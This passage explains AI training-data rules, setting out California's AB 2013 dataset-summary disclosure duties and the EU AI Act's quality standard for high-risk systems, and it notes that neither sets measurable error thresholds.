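California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI systems to post a summary of their training datasets. The summary covers the sources or owners, the number and types of data points, the dates of collection, and whether the data include copyrighted, personal or synthetic material. Developers must also state whether they cleaned or modified the data, and for what purpose. This is the closest either disclosure duty comes to addressing quality, but a developer can comply by writing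 that it removed spam and duplicates, without stating how much of each remained.

The AI Act sets a quality standard elsewhere, for the training data of high-risk systems such as those that screen job applicants. The data must be free of errors "to the best extent possible" and complete for the system's intended purpose. The Act does not set a maximum error rate or prescribe how to measure one.
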